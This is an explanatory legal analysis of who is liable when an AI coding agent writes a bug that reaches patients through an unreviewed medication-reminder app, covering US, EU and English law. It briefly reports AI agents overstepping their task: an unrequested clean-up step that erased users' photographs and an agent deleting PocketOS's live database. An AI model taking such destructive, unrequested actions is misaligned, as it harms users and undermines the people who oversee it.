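Weighing the cost of a safer design resembles applying the Hand formula, but the costs are different. In negligence, the court would compare the patient's risk with the $50 it might have cost to read the change, while in a design claim it would compare the reminder function with a safer one. A function that sends one reminder costs no more to run than one that sends two, so the company would lose that comparison even if the bug had been very expensive to find. The company might argue that the real alternative was a more thoroughly tested app, with a higher price and slower updates.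 A judge who accepted that would again have to decide how much review was reasonable, as in negligence.

The patient would prefer to call the double reminder a manufacturing defect, since the programmer wanted one reminder at each chosen time and the code sent two. But manufacturing defects traditionally affect a few units, whereas this bug is in every copy of the app. Courts have not settled how to classify such bugs. They may not always need to, because the Restatement also lets a jury infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause. If the company had instead deliberately specified a second alert for patients who ignored the first, the code would match the design. The patient would then have to argue that the design itself was defective, or that the company should have warned that the second alert did not mean a second dose.

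### Why American courts left software out

The Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, count if their distribution and use are similar enough. Software fits this definition awkwardly. A business that commissions a custom program is paying for a programmer's work, which looks like a service, and strict liability does not apply to services. Apps often provide information, which courts have usually not treated as a product either.

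In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher was not liable, because product liability law concerns physical objects, not the ideas in a book. The judges distinguished aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, much like a compass. They remarked that software might be a product when it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

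Courts have not followed that remark consistently. *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) concerned an algorithm that New Jersey judges used to estimate how likely defendants were to reoffend if released before trial. A mother sued its creator after a released man allegedly murdered her son. The Third Circuit held that the algorithm was not a product under New Jersey law, partly because nobody distributed it commercially and partly because it supplied information and guidance.

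The medication reminder resembles a chart or a compass more than a book, because patients rely on it to go off at the right time rather than read it for its ideas. The company also distributes the app commercially, even though patients get it free, because it is part of what clinics pay for.

### An AI chatbot as a product

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) went further towards treating software as a product. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the company's chatbot app. The company argued that the app was not a product, but Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, held that it was a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as its failure to confirm users' ages. She held that it was not a product for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also let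 Garcia proceed against Google, which allegedly made a component of the app.

Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she did not decide whether the app was defective. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury or an appeals court had considered the question.

Her distinction would help the injured patient, whose complaint is that a function fired twice. It would help less if the app had displayed a wrong dose that the agent had copied from an unreliable website. The code would then have worked as designed, and the company could argue that only the information was wrong.

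### What the social media jury decided

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman, K.G.M., who had used their platforms compulsively since early childhood. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). The verdict was not a product liability ruling, though it can look like one because so much of the evidence concerned design features such as infinite scrolling.

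The jury never considered product liability. Judge Carolyn Kuhl had rejected those claims in October 2023 while letting negligence claims continue, as the *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024) records. She reasoned that social media platforms are not products, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

The jurors answered yes to all seven questions on the Superior Court of California's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube. The first two were whether YouTube was negligent "in the design or operation" of its platform and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. The other five concerned warnings, including whether YouTube should have known that the platform was likely to endanger minors, whether users would fail to realise this, and whether a reasonable platform designer or operator would have warned them. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report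 that the jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days and also found Meta negligent.

A claimant can therefore challenge the design of software without persuading a judge that the software is a product, but has to prove that the company designed or operated it carelessly. The verdict would help the injured patient argue that a careless company should pay, but it would not help if the company had reviewed the reminder change carefully and still missed the bug.

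Judge Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict on 9 June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed on 7 July and YouTube on 13 July, as Jacqueline So (2026) reports in *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*. The appeals may not settle whether platforms are products, because the companies are challenging a negligence verdict.

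Lawyers have also asked Kuhl to allow a strict liability claim by a Florida minor. She heard argument and reserved her decision, according to Daily Journal's *Social media plaintiff's counsel make 2nd try at strict liability claim*. In July a Florida teenager, apparently the same one, dropped a case against Meta days before trial, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*. Meta settled with another plaintiff in October, during jury selection for the second Los Angeles trial, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. Settlements postpone the rulings that other software companies and their customers need.

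### A bill that would cover the agent but not the app

Congress could decide the question by statute. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective design, inadequate warnings and broken express warranties. A deployer could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

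The bill would probably do little about the failure to review the reminder change. The coding agent is an AI system, so the patient might be able to sue its developer. But the reminder app is ordinary software, even though an AI system wrote it, so the bill would leave the patient's claim against the scheduling company, which released the code unread, to state law.

### The European Union's new rules

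The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a directive from 1985, defines software as a product, whether customers install it on a device, reach it through the cloud or subscribe to it as a service. It treats software developers, including providers of AI systems, as manufacturers. It excludes information and "the mere source code of software", so printing a faulty program in a textbook would not make the author liable. It covers the reminder app, even though patients don't pay for it, because the company supplies it in the course of business.

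A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public at large, rather than the particular injured person, is entitled to expect. Courts must also consider any reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of the intended users. People who use a medication reminder may be elderly or forgetful, so it is unreasonable to expect them to count the alerts. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so the company would gain little by telling patients that nobody had reviewed the update. A later repair does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective.

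The directive looks stricter than American design law because it does not require the claimant to propose a safer design, but the difference may be smaller in practice. Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered the cost of safer designs in a 2009 airbag case, under the law that implemented the old directive. National judges could also consider cost when deciding what safety people are entitled to expect from software, since nobody expects it to be free of bugs. Cost would still be a weak defense for a reminder that tells patients to take a drug twice.

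Only human beings can claim, although an insurer that has compensated an injured person may take over the claim. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property other than the defective product. Pure economic loss alone is not enough, so the clinic cannot claim for its lost revenue, and neither could a doctor who owned it personally.

The directive also covers the destruction or corruption of data, including the erased photographs. If the patient can restore them free from a backup, there may be no financial loss to compensate. Otherwise, the company must pay for the loss, including the cost of recovering the files. The directive covers a laptop that its owner uses both at home and for work, but not a file used even partly for work. The patient could not claim for any photographs they had put in a professional portfolio.

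National law determines how compensation is calculated and whether it covers distress. Someone who loses irreplaceable pictures could therefore win the case but receive little more than the cost of hiring a data recovery firm.

A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it first marketed the product. This defence makes sense for a kettle, which leaves the manufacturer's control when it leaves the factory, but less sense for an app that the company can change every night. The directive therefore removes the defence for defects caused by software or updates within the manufacturer's control. In the clinic case, the company could not avoid liability by showing that the app had no defect until the agent changed it.

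The same applies if a product becomes unsafe because the manufacturer failed to supply a necessary update. But a patient who carelessly ignored an available repair might receive less compensation.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and supplies it to others becomes liable as a manufacturer. Where no safety rule defines "substantial", the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create or change a hazard or increase the risk. The clinic could become a manufacturer if it used its own agent to add a dosage calculator to the app without the company's consent, but not if it only changed the background colour.

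Programmers who give away open-source code outside any commercial activity are exempt from product liability. The exemption doesn't protect a company that puts their code into its own product. If the agent had copied the faulty reminder function from a volunteer's free library, the scheduling company would still be liable and the volunteer would not. Software can be commercial even if nobody pays money for it, for example when users supply personal data that the provider uses for purposes beyond security, compatibility and interoperability.

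### When the directive starts to apply

Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software. The cutoff date is easy to apply to a product that doesn't change after sale, such as a kettle, but harder to apply to an app that a company launched in 2024 and has updated every week since.

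A substantial modification turns an old app into a new product from the date of the change. A small faulty update may not count as a substantial modification, even if it is dangerous. The patient could argue that the update is itself software that the company first marketed after the deadline. The directive gives this argument some support, because it treats updates as components and the manufacturer of a defective component can be liable. But the company would reply that weekly updates would then bring almost every old app under the new rules and make the transition period meaningless. Courts have not yet had to choose between these readings.

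If a state missed the deadline, the patient could not rely on the directive in a suit against the scheduling company, because EU law generally does not let one private party enforce a directive directly against another. National judges would still have to interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the patient might be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay. Northern Ireland, which still follows many EU rules on goods, is also due to adopt the directive.

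### Can the company say that nobody could have found the bug?

The directive keeps a defence for defects that scientific and technical knowledge could not reveal while the product was within the manufacturer's control. The test is objective and depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible during that period, regardless of what the manufacturer knew. Member states may remove the defence in some circumstances.

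This defence would fail in the clinic case if a competent programmer could have found the double reminder by reading the function, even though the company had thousands of other changes waiting and its tests had passed. In negligence, the company could argue that finding the bug would have cost too much, but under this defence it has to prove that nobody could have found it.

The defence is more plausible for a feature that keeps learning after release and behaves in a way no known test could have predicted. But the directive's explanatory text says a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" and that behaviour causes harm. Courts will have to reconcile this with the defence, probably by asking whether experts could have discovered the general danger, even if they couldn't have predicted the particular mistake.

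The company cannot exclude or cap its liability to the patient by contract. It also cannot reduce that liability by showing that a third party contributed to the harm, although it may be able to recover some of the money from another liable company. The patient's carelessness can still reduce the damages.

### Disclosure and presumptions

An injured patient usually cannot see the code, the agent's logs or the record of the merge. In many European countries, litigants also lack the general right to search the other side's files that American litigants have in discovery. Article 9 of the directive lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence.

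The disclosure order must be necessary and proportionate. Judges can protect trade secrets and require the company to present technical evidence in an understandable form. According to the directive's explanatory text, the company may also have to create new documents by compiling or classifying evidence it already holds. A company could therefore have to explain thousands of lines of agent logs, not just hand them over.

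Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the claimant but in some circumstances requires courts to presume a defect, a causal link or both. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

| What has happened | What the court presumes | Example from the clinic case |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | The company withholds the code for the reminder change |
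| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | The app breaks a rule that protects patients from wrong doses |
| An obvious malfunction causes the harm during ordinary use | Defect | The app sends two reminders for one dose |
| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Causal link | The patient takes two doses after two reminders |
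| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | The bug appears only on some phones, and experts cannot reproduce it |

The last presumption is the most controversial. It is meant to help claimants in technically complex cases, and the directive gives machine learning as an example. A claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is difficult. Manufacturers can fairly object that a court might hold them liable for a product that was merely "likely" to be defective. The drafters answer that manufacturers have the expertise and the records, so they are better able to show what happened.

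Missing review does not make the app defective, but it can make a presumption harder to rebut. A company that tested the reminder function thoroughly and recorded the results can use them as evidence. One that merged the code without reading it may have only a few passing tests and the agent's own account of its work.

The patient in the clinic case probably would not need the last presumption, because two alerts for one dose look like an obvious malfunction and an overdose is the typical result. The presumption would be more useful to someone whose app behaved normally again after an agent had rewritten the same function several times.

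### How breaking a safety rule can help a claimant

The second row of the table connects liability to safety regulation. One important example is the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers of digital products to protect them against attack, handle security flaws, and regularly test and review the products' security. Regulators will be able to fine companies up to €15 million or 2.5% of global turnover, whichever is higher, according to Martin (2026) in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*. The main duties take effect in December 2027.

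Those fines do not compensate victims, but a victim could use the breach to obtain a presumption that the product was defective. Suppose the agent had left the app with a password that nobody could change, and an attacker had used it to delete patients' photographs. Someone who lost photographs could point to the breached security rule instead of having to prove that the app was unsafe.

A breach helps a claimant only if the broken rule protects against the kind of harm that occurred. A cybersecurity rule would not help the patient who took a double dose because of an ordinary bug. The clean-up step is less clear, since the Act also requires products to protect stored data against changes users have not authorised. The patient could argue that this covers deletion by the manufacturer's own update, while the company could reply that the rule covers only attacks.

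It is also unclear whether failing to review code for security would be enough by itself to trigger the presumption. The presumption applies when the product breaks a safety requirement, but a missing review is a fault in the company's process. The patient would do better to identify an insecure feature that resulted from the missing review.

A simple reminder app is unlikely to be a medical device, but an app that calculates doses might be. If so, it would have to meet the EU's medical device requirements, which directly concern patients' safety and would support the overdose claim much better than a cybersecurity rule would.

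### The AI liability law that Europe abandoned

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have made fault-based claims easier, without introducing strict liability, by giving claimants access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and letting courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output.

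Members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to revive the withdrawn proposal for AI liability rules. In an October 2026 debate, socialist and Green members called for new rules, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay damages. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act, which regulates AI systems directly, already gives Europe a full rulebook.

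Van Sparrentak's comparison fits the product liability directive better than the abandoned proposal. Under the directive's new rules, a manufacturer will already be liable without fault if its AI product physically injures a consumer. Kokalari's answer is also incomplete, because regulators can enforce rules without anyone being compensated. The main gap is that the product liability directive excludes businesses and financial losses. The abandoned proposal could have helped businesses claim for such losses where national law allowed it.

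Even so, the proposal might not have helped the clinic. Its explanatory text excluded cases where an AI system only supplied information or advice and a human then caused the damage by acting on it. The scheduling company could argue that the agent merely proposed a change, which the programmer chose to merge. The presumption also linked a defendant's fault to the AI's output, but the programmer's failure to read the change came after the agent had produced it. A new law for agents would need to cover fault that occurs when their work is released.

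### England's Consumer Protection Act

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 implemented the EU's old directive and remains in force in England. It defines a product as goods or electricity. In the *St Albans* case about a council's tax software, an appeal judge remarked that a computer disk counts as goods but the program on it does not. On that reasoning, a downloaded app falls outside the Act, although Martin calls software's status a legal grey area.

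The distinction produces odd results. If the company sold a pill dispenser that beeped twice because of faulty code, the dispenser would be a product and the injured patient could sue under the Act. But a patient injured by the same code in an app on their own phone would generally have to prove negligence.

The dispenser's owner could also lose if the bug arrived in a later update. The Act gives the manufacturer a defence if the defect did not exist when it supplied the product. That rule suited goods nobody could alter remotely after the sale, but it could now excuse a company whose agent broke a working dispenser with an update. The Act's version of the state-of-knowledge defence also refers to what a producer of similar products "might be expected" to have discovered, which gives the company more room to argue about what it could realistically have discovered.

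English judges have disagreed about whether the cost of avoiding a danger affects what safety people can expect. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions at a time when no test could screen every bag of blood. The judge held that the infected blood was defective and refused to consider whether anyone could have avoided the infection. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), another judge considered an artificial hip that had broken and thought that risks, benefits and costs could all be relevant. On the first approach, it would not matter how hard the company had tried to find the double reminder. On the second, the company would have an argument, but a weak one, since a reminder that fires twice has no benefit to weigh against its danger.

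The Law Commission has begun to review these rules. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) describe the Act as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. According to CMS's *Product Liability reform*, the terms of reference include AI's opacity and autonomy among the difficulties for people harmed by it.

The Law Commission opened a public consultation on 8 October 2026. *Product liability* lists its provisional proposals, which would extend the definition of a product to software and AI systems, including downloads. They would also compensate people for lost data, clarify who is liable for products modified after supply, and let courts presume a defect in some cases. The existing defences would remain, with changes to make them work for digital products. If those changes do not deal with updates, the patient with the pill dispenser could still lose their claim.

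These proposals resemble the EU directive, but they are much further from becoming law. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report late that year. Parliament would then have to pass legislation. In its October 2026 budget, the government separately promised to consult on who should be liable for cyber breaches. Martin notes that the government has not said whether it favours a right to sue, new statutory duties on suppliers, or both. The trade group for large software companies has opposed such liability, arguing that it would stifle innovation.

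### The clinic case in three legal systems

The consequences of the same merge therefore depend on where the patients live. The European column applies if the app is a product first marketed after the directive's starting date, in a member state that has adopted the directive.

| Product liability claim | United States | European Union | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient who took a double dose | Possible if the court treats the app as a product | Strong | Generally none for a downloaded app |
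| Patient whose photographs were erased | Uncertain, because the court must also decide whether data are property | Covered, unless a free backup exists or the files were used for work | Generally none |
| Clinic that lost revenue | None in most cases, because of the economic loss rule | None | None |

The English patients can still sue in negligence, and the American ones would normally plead both kinds of claim in case the judge decides the app is not a product. The clinic has to rely mainly on its contract in all three systems.

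Product liability also does little for the clients of lawyers and consultants. A misleading report or a brief with invented citations counts as information or part of a service, not as a product, even if an AI agent produced it and nobody checked it. Engineering is a partial exception in Europe, because the directive treats digital files that control manufacturing machinery as products. If an agent made an error in a 3D-printing file for a wheelchair part, and the part broke and injured the wheelchair's user, the company that supplied the file commercially could be liable without fault. If the same error appeared only in a written engineering report, the injured person would have to prove that somebody had been careless.

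## How can a claimant prove that missing review caused the loss?

In negligence, a claimant must show that the careless part of the defendant's conduct caused the harm. Ramakrishnan explains that this is a stricter test than showing that the defendant was careless and also caused the injury. In the clinic case, releasing the reminder change plainly caused the overdose, but the company was careless only in releasing it unread. The injured patient must therefore show that a reasonable review would probably have caught the double reminder in time for the company to fix it. A product liability claim doesn't require this proof, and Europe's presumptions of defect make such a claim easier still.

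### An obvious fault and a subtle one

If the new code sent two reminders for every dose, anyone who set one reminder on a spare phone would have heard two alerts. The company could hardly deny that a minimal check would have exposed the fault. Delta makes the same argument in its suit against CrowdStrike about testing the update on a single computer.

Suppose instead that the duplicate appears only on the night the clocks go back. The hour between 1 and 2 a.m. happens twice that night, so a patient who takes a drug at 1:30 a.m., 9:30 a.m. and 5:30 p.m. gets the 1:30 a.m. reminder twice. The code looks correct and works when tested on any other night. If only 6 in 20 competent programmers would notice the fault, reading the code would probably have made no difference, and the claim would fail.

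The patient's lawyer could respond that the company should have taken a different precaution, an automated test that moves a phone through a clock change, because clock changes are a familiar source of bugs. That test would almost certainly have exposed the fault, but the company could reply that reasonable care did not require it. More thorough precautions are more likely to have prevented the harm but harder to present as the minimum a careful firm would do. The patient needs a precaution that reasonable care required and that would have prevented the harm, and finding one seems achievable for an app that schedules medicine at night.

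The company might also say that its reviewers were so rushed that they would have approved the change anyway. English law addresses this argument in *Bolitho*, where a doctor who failed to come to a boy said she would not have put a tube in his airway even if she had come. The Lords held that the family could still have won by showing that any competent doctor would have used one. By the same reasoning, a company can't escape liability for a missing review by proving that its review would have been careless too.

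### How probable is probable enough?

The California Supreme Court's *Saelzler v. Advanced Group 400* (2001) shows how demanding the test can be. Attackers assaulted Marianne Saelzler while she was delivering a package to an apartment complex. Her expert thought that daytime guards and working gates would have prevented the attack. The court ruled for the owners without a trial because she could not show it was "more probable than not" that these measures would have done so. Nobody had identified the attackers, who might have been residents allowed through the gates.

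Davies argues in *Undercutting Premises Liability* that the *Saelzler* decision upsets the balance between judge and jury. Software claimants have one advantage over Saelzler: experts can read the same code that a reviewer would have read, whereas nobody can repeat the attack with a guard present.

Spectators who sued after an assault at a Los Angeles Rams game failed for the same reason as Saelzler. WSHB's *Rams football fan learns that in order to score in court* quotes the rule from *Ortega v. Kmart* (2001) that a "mere possibility" of causation is not enough, and that a claim fails if the odds are even. But the customer in *Ortega*, who had slipped on spilled milk, won. The store could not show when anyone had last inspected the aisle, so the court let the jury infer that the milk had been there long enough for a reasonable inspection to find it. A patient could use *Ortega* against a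 company with no record of a review, at least for the every-dose fault. It would help less with the clock-change fault, because most programmers could read the reminder code and miss the problem, which is harder to spot than a puddle in an aisle.

The rule is also all or nothing. The patient receives full compensation if review had a 51% chance of catching the bug, but nothing if the chance was 49%. Many American states make an exception for patients whose doctors carelessly reduced their chance of recovery, and compensate them for the lost chance. English courts have refused to do so in personal injury cases, and American courts have mostly limited the exception to medicine.

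### What the records can show

The patient's lawyer would start with the version history, which preserves the changed lines, and then look at the people and systems that handled them.

| Record | What it can show | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | Which lines changed, when and under whose name | Whether anyone understood them |
| Approval record | Which account approved the change, and how soon | Whether anyone read it |
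| Agent logs | The instructions, the steps taken and any warnings | Why the model took those steps |
| Test results | Which checks ran and what they found | What nobody thought to test |
| Release records | When the change reached the patient's phone | Whether a review would have stopped it |

Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) advises lawyers to consider early whether such evidence exists and how to preserve it. It also lists model cards, in which developers describe a model's abilities and limits.

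An approval record is easy to mistake for proof of review. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares the documentation for four coding agents with the contract terms that govern such tools, at nine steps from assigning a task to deploying the result. Most of the terms make the customer responsible for checking the output, but Farrag and Saber found no documented record that would show whether anyone had done so. An approval shows only that a person or system with the necessary authority gave it, so a programmer who approves code without reading it leaves the same record as one who spends an hour on it.

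GitHub's audit log does not distinguish an approval from a review that only comments, and it keeps entries for 180 days. The page for the change usually shows the approval for longer, but it does not show what the approver looked at. The approver may also be software. Cursor sells a feature that approves changes below a risk level the customer has set, and GitHub announced a similar option in September 2026.

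A lawyer can sometimes learn more from the timing of the approval. If the programmer approved 300 changed lines 20 seconds after they arrived, nobody will believe the programmer read them carefully. But a lack of comments proves little. Farrag and Saber cite a study by Peralta and colleagues, who inspected 717 agent-written changes by hand. Only 15.4% of the merged changes showed explicit reviewer involvement, though someone may still have read the others.

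Farrag and Saber want platforms to distinguish approvals from comments and to show whether an agent wrote the change, who approved it and whether the writer and approver were the same party. They also want a record that the responsible party formed a judgement before the merge. They acknowledge the objection that a compulsory record might prove only that people had followed the procedure. A box marked "I have read this" would have that weakness. A note that the reviewer had set a reminder for 9 a.m. and received one alert would be more useful, because a court could compare it with what the code does. An agent could write such a note too, so the firm would also need to record who did the test.

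Many programmers already want something similar for their own purposes. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 119 survey respondents (59.5%) said that before reviewing an AI-written change, they ask for things like a human rationale, disclosure of AI use and a clear human owner. Rahman and colleagues also found that reviewers value clear statements of ownership. If the scheduling company worked this way, the patient's lawyer would at least have a named person to question about the reminder function.

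### Testing what a reviewer would have noticed

Experts can also run experiments, which the UK taskforce expects to fill some gaps in the factual evidence, according to Mandagere. For a missing review, the most direct experiment is to ask programmers who know nothing about the overdose to review the change. They should have similar experience to the company's staff and the same tools and time, and the change should be mixed in with ordinary ones so that they don't know where to look.

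If 14 of 20 programmers find the bug, that suggests a 70% chance that review would have caught it, which is enough for the patient to win on this point. The company's expert would point out that with so few programmers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The company could add that people read more carefully in an experiment than at work. The patient could reply that the legal test is what a reasonable review would have found, not a hurried one.

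If reasonable care required AI review, the test is cheaper. Yang and colleagues measured a cost of $3 a review, so an expert could repeat the review 100 times for about $300. The expert would have to use a model that was available when the company merged the change, since a later model might find bugs that the earlier one would have missed.

Rerunning the coding agent can show how often it writes the same bug, but not whether a reviewer would have noticed it. If the bug appears in 30 of 100 attempts, the toolmaker may have sold an unreliable agent, and the company may have had reason to expect defects. The expert also needs the original instructions, code and model version, and the toolmaker may have withdrawn the model. Even if the expert has all of these, the reasoning behind an output may not be recoverable, as Enyo Law note.

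### When the records are missing

American federal courts can penalise a party that loses electronic evidence it should have preserved for a lawsuit. But under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may let jurors presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. If GitHub's log entries expired before anyone expected a claim, the company has not broken this rule. The rule also doesn't cover review notes that nobody wrote. The patient's lawyer should therefore ask the company as soon as possible to preserve its records.

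English courts can be more generous to claimants when the defendant failed to create evidence that it should have created. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), a shipping company should have measured the noise on its ships but had not, which made it hard to prove that noise had damaged a seaman's hearing. The Court of Appeal judged the claimant's evidence benevolently and the company's critically, because the company's breach had caused the difficulty. Mandagere reports that the taskforce would apply the same approach to a developer that failed to record an AI system's inputs when it should have, or a professional who similarly failed to record why an output was reliable.

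*Keefe* would help the patient if reasonable care required the company to keep review records. It would not save a claim over the clock-change fault, because the code still exists and experts can show that most reviewers would have missed the problem.

APIL, an association of lawyers who act for injured people, warned that even with the taskforce's draft, uncertainty over causation would make these cases very risky for law firms, so injured people might struggle to find a lawyer. They are most likely to struggle when little evidence links the AI to the injury. A case is much easier to finance when a patient has two alerts on a phone and the version history contains the faulty code.

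### What a court can infer from the accident

An accident can itself be evidence of carelessness, a principle lawyers call *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by, who could not say how it had happened. The court held that barrels do not ordinarily fall from warehouses unless somebody has been careless, so the owner had to answer the claim.

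Casey (2020) argues in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* that a claimant in a robot accident case doesn't have to find the faulty line of code, because courts can infer fault from the circumstances of the accident and the machine's detailed logs.

A software bug doesn't always justify that inference, because careful firms release bugs too. The every-dose fault probably does, since a company taking even basic care would have noticed it, but the clock-change fault probably doesn't. In any case, *res ipsa loquitur* mainly helps to prove breach, and a patient who can show that nobody read a change to a medication reminder may already have enough evidence of breach.

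Courts sometimes infer causation in a similar way. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), staff at a naval hospital prescribed Patricia Zuchowicz twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she later died of a lung disease. It was hard to prove that the excess, rather than the drug itself, had caused the disease. Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it increases the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that accident happens, a court may infer that the negligence caused it. *Self-Proving Causation* (Abraham, 2013) examines when such reasoning is justified.

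Skipping review is careless because it lets dangerous bugs reach patients, and a dangerous bug reached this patient. Calabresi's reasoning would let a jury infer, without an experiment, that the missing review caused the loss. The company could still rebut that inference with evidence that competent reviewers miss the clock-change fault. Ramakrishnan notes that Calabresi's approach may be especially generous to claimants, though many courts require less proof of causation when the evidence of negligence is strong.

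The California Supreme Court went further in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970). A father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the required warning sign, and nobody saw what happened. The court made the motel prove that its breach had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A reviewer might similarly have left a record of what the code did and what checks it passed. But three decades later the same court left the burden of proof on Saelzler, so a patient could not count on this argument.

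Fischer (1992) uses the example of a drunk person who falls down badly lit stairs. Fischer argues that the facts alone cannot show whether better lighting would have prevented the fall in such cases, so courts have to decide on policy grounds who should bear the uncertainty. Causation is usually easier to prove when code review is missing because, unlike the fall, the review can be repeated. An expert can show the same change to 20 reviewers and count how many catch the defect.

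### English rules for harm with several causes

English courts sometimes relax the "but for" test. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had developed a cancer after several employers exposed them to asbestos. Scientists could not tell which exposure was responsible, so the House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer's breach to have materially increased the risk. According to Mandagere, the taskforce suggests that the opacity of AI might lead a court to take a similar approach.

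*Fairchild*'s increase-in-risk test seems poorly suited to missing review. The uncertainty in the clinic case is about what a human reviewer would have noticed, and courts regularly decide on the balance of probabilities what people would have done. If an increase in risk were enough, every firm that skipped a review would be liable for every bug the review might have caught.

The other exception, material contribution to damage, applies when several wrongdoers contribute to one harm. Mishcon de Reya explain that it covers contributions that were neither necessary nor sufficient by themselves. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by an AI system, whose discharges together push a river's pollution over a threshold. If both discharges were needed to reach the threshold, each would satisfy the "but for" test.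 The exception matters when there are three plants and any two would have been enough, because each plant's owner could otherwise argue that the other two plants would have caused the harm anyway.

If three suppliers released unreviewed updates that overloaded a clinic's server, and any two would have crashed it, each supplier could argue that the crash would have happened without its update. An exception to the but-for test for such cases does not help when the only question is whether a reviewer would have caught one company's bug. The exception is also unnecessary when an unreliable agent writes a bug and a programmer carelessly merges it, since the harm may have required both failures.

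### Should a model's malfunction be enough?

Ramakrishnan wants courts to adopt a "malfunction doctrine" for AI models. If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, a jury could find the developer negligent without expert testimony or any other evidence of breach. Many American states already have a similar rule for products that obviously malfunction. The developer could still present evidence that it had been careful. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had not been negligent.

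The main practical reason not to require claimants to prove carelessness is that they may struggle to find independent experts. Many people who understand the most advanced models used to work for the companies that make them, may own shares in those companies, or depend on them for access. One objection is that claimants who don't have to prove carelessness have less reason to uncover internal documents that the public ought to see. Ramakrishnan replies that a claimant with a strong case should not have to bear extra costs for the public's benefit, and that people suing OpenAI have looked for such evidence anyway.

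Ramakrishnan defines a malfunction in two ways. The first definition uses the same test as Ramakrishnan's proposed duty of care, which is whether the behaviour would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it. An ordinary coding mistake would not meet that test. The second definition covers behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation held by the model's user or third parties. It is more promising for the patient, who certainly expected one reminder for one dose.

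But that expectation was about the app. The coding agent's user was a programmer, who knows that agents sometimes write faulty code. Ramakrishnan's argument also depends on the behaviour being strong evidence that the developer was careless, but even a very careful developer's model will write some bugs. Treating every harmful bug as a malfunction would bring the doctrine much closer to strict liability. The unrequested clean-up step that erased family photographs is a stronger candidate for a malfunction, and the deletion of PocketOS's live database is stronger still.

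Even then, the doctrine would help the patient prove only the model developer's breach. The patient would still have to prove causation, and a claim against the scheduling company would depend on what its own staff should have done.

### Does it matter that nobody can explain the model?

Abraham and Sharkey argue that conventional tort law can deal with many AI harms even when nobody can see how the system reached its output. Courts can ask whether the defendant behaved reasonably or whether a product's design was defective, and both standards are objective, so neither depends on the system's internal workings. Ramakrishnan similarly points out that courts judge human mistakes without understanding the neuroscience behind them.

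This argument works well for unread code. A reviewer examines the code rather than the model, so they can read the reminder function even if nobody knows why the agent wrote it that way. The argument also works when an agent acts directly on a live system. A court doesn't need to know why the agent deleted PocketOS's database to conclude that requiring permission would have stopped the agent from deleting it on its own.

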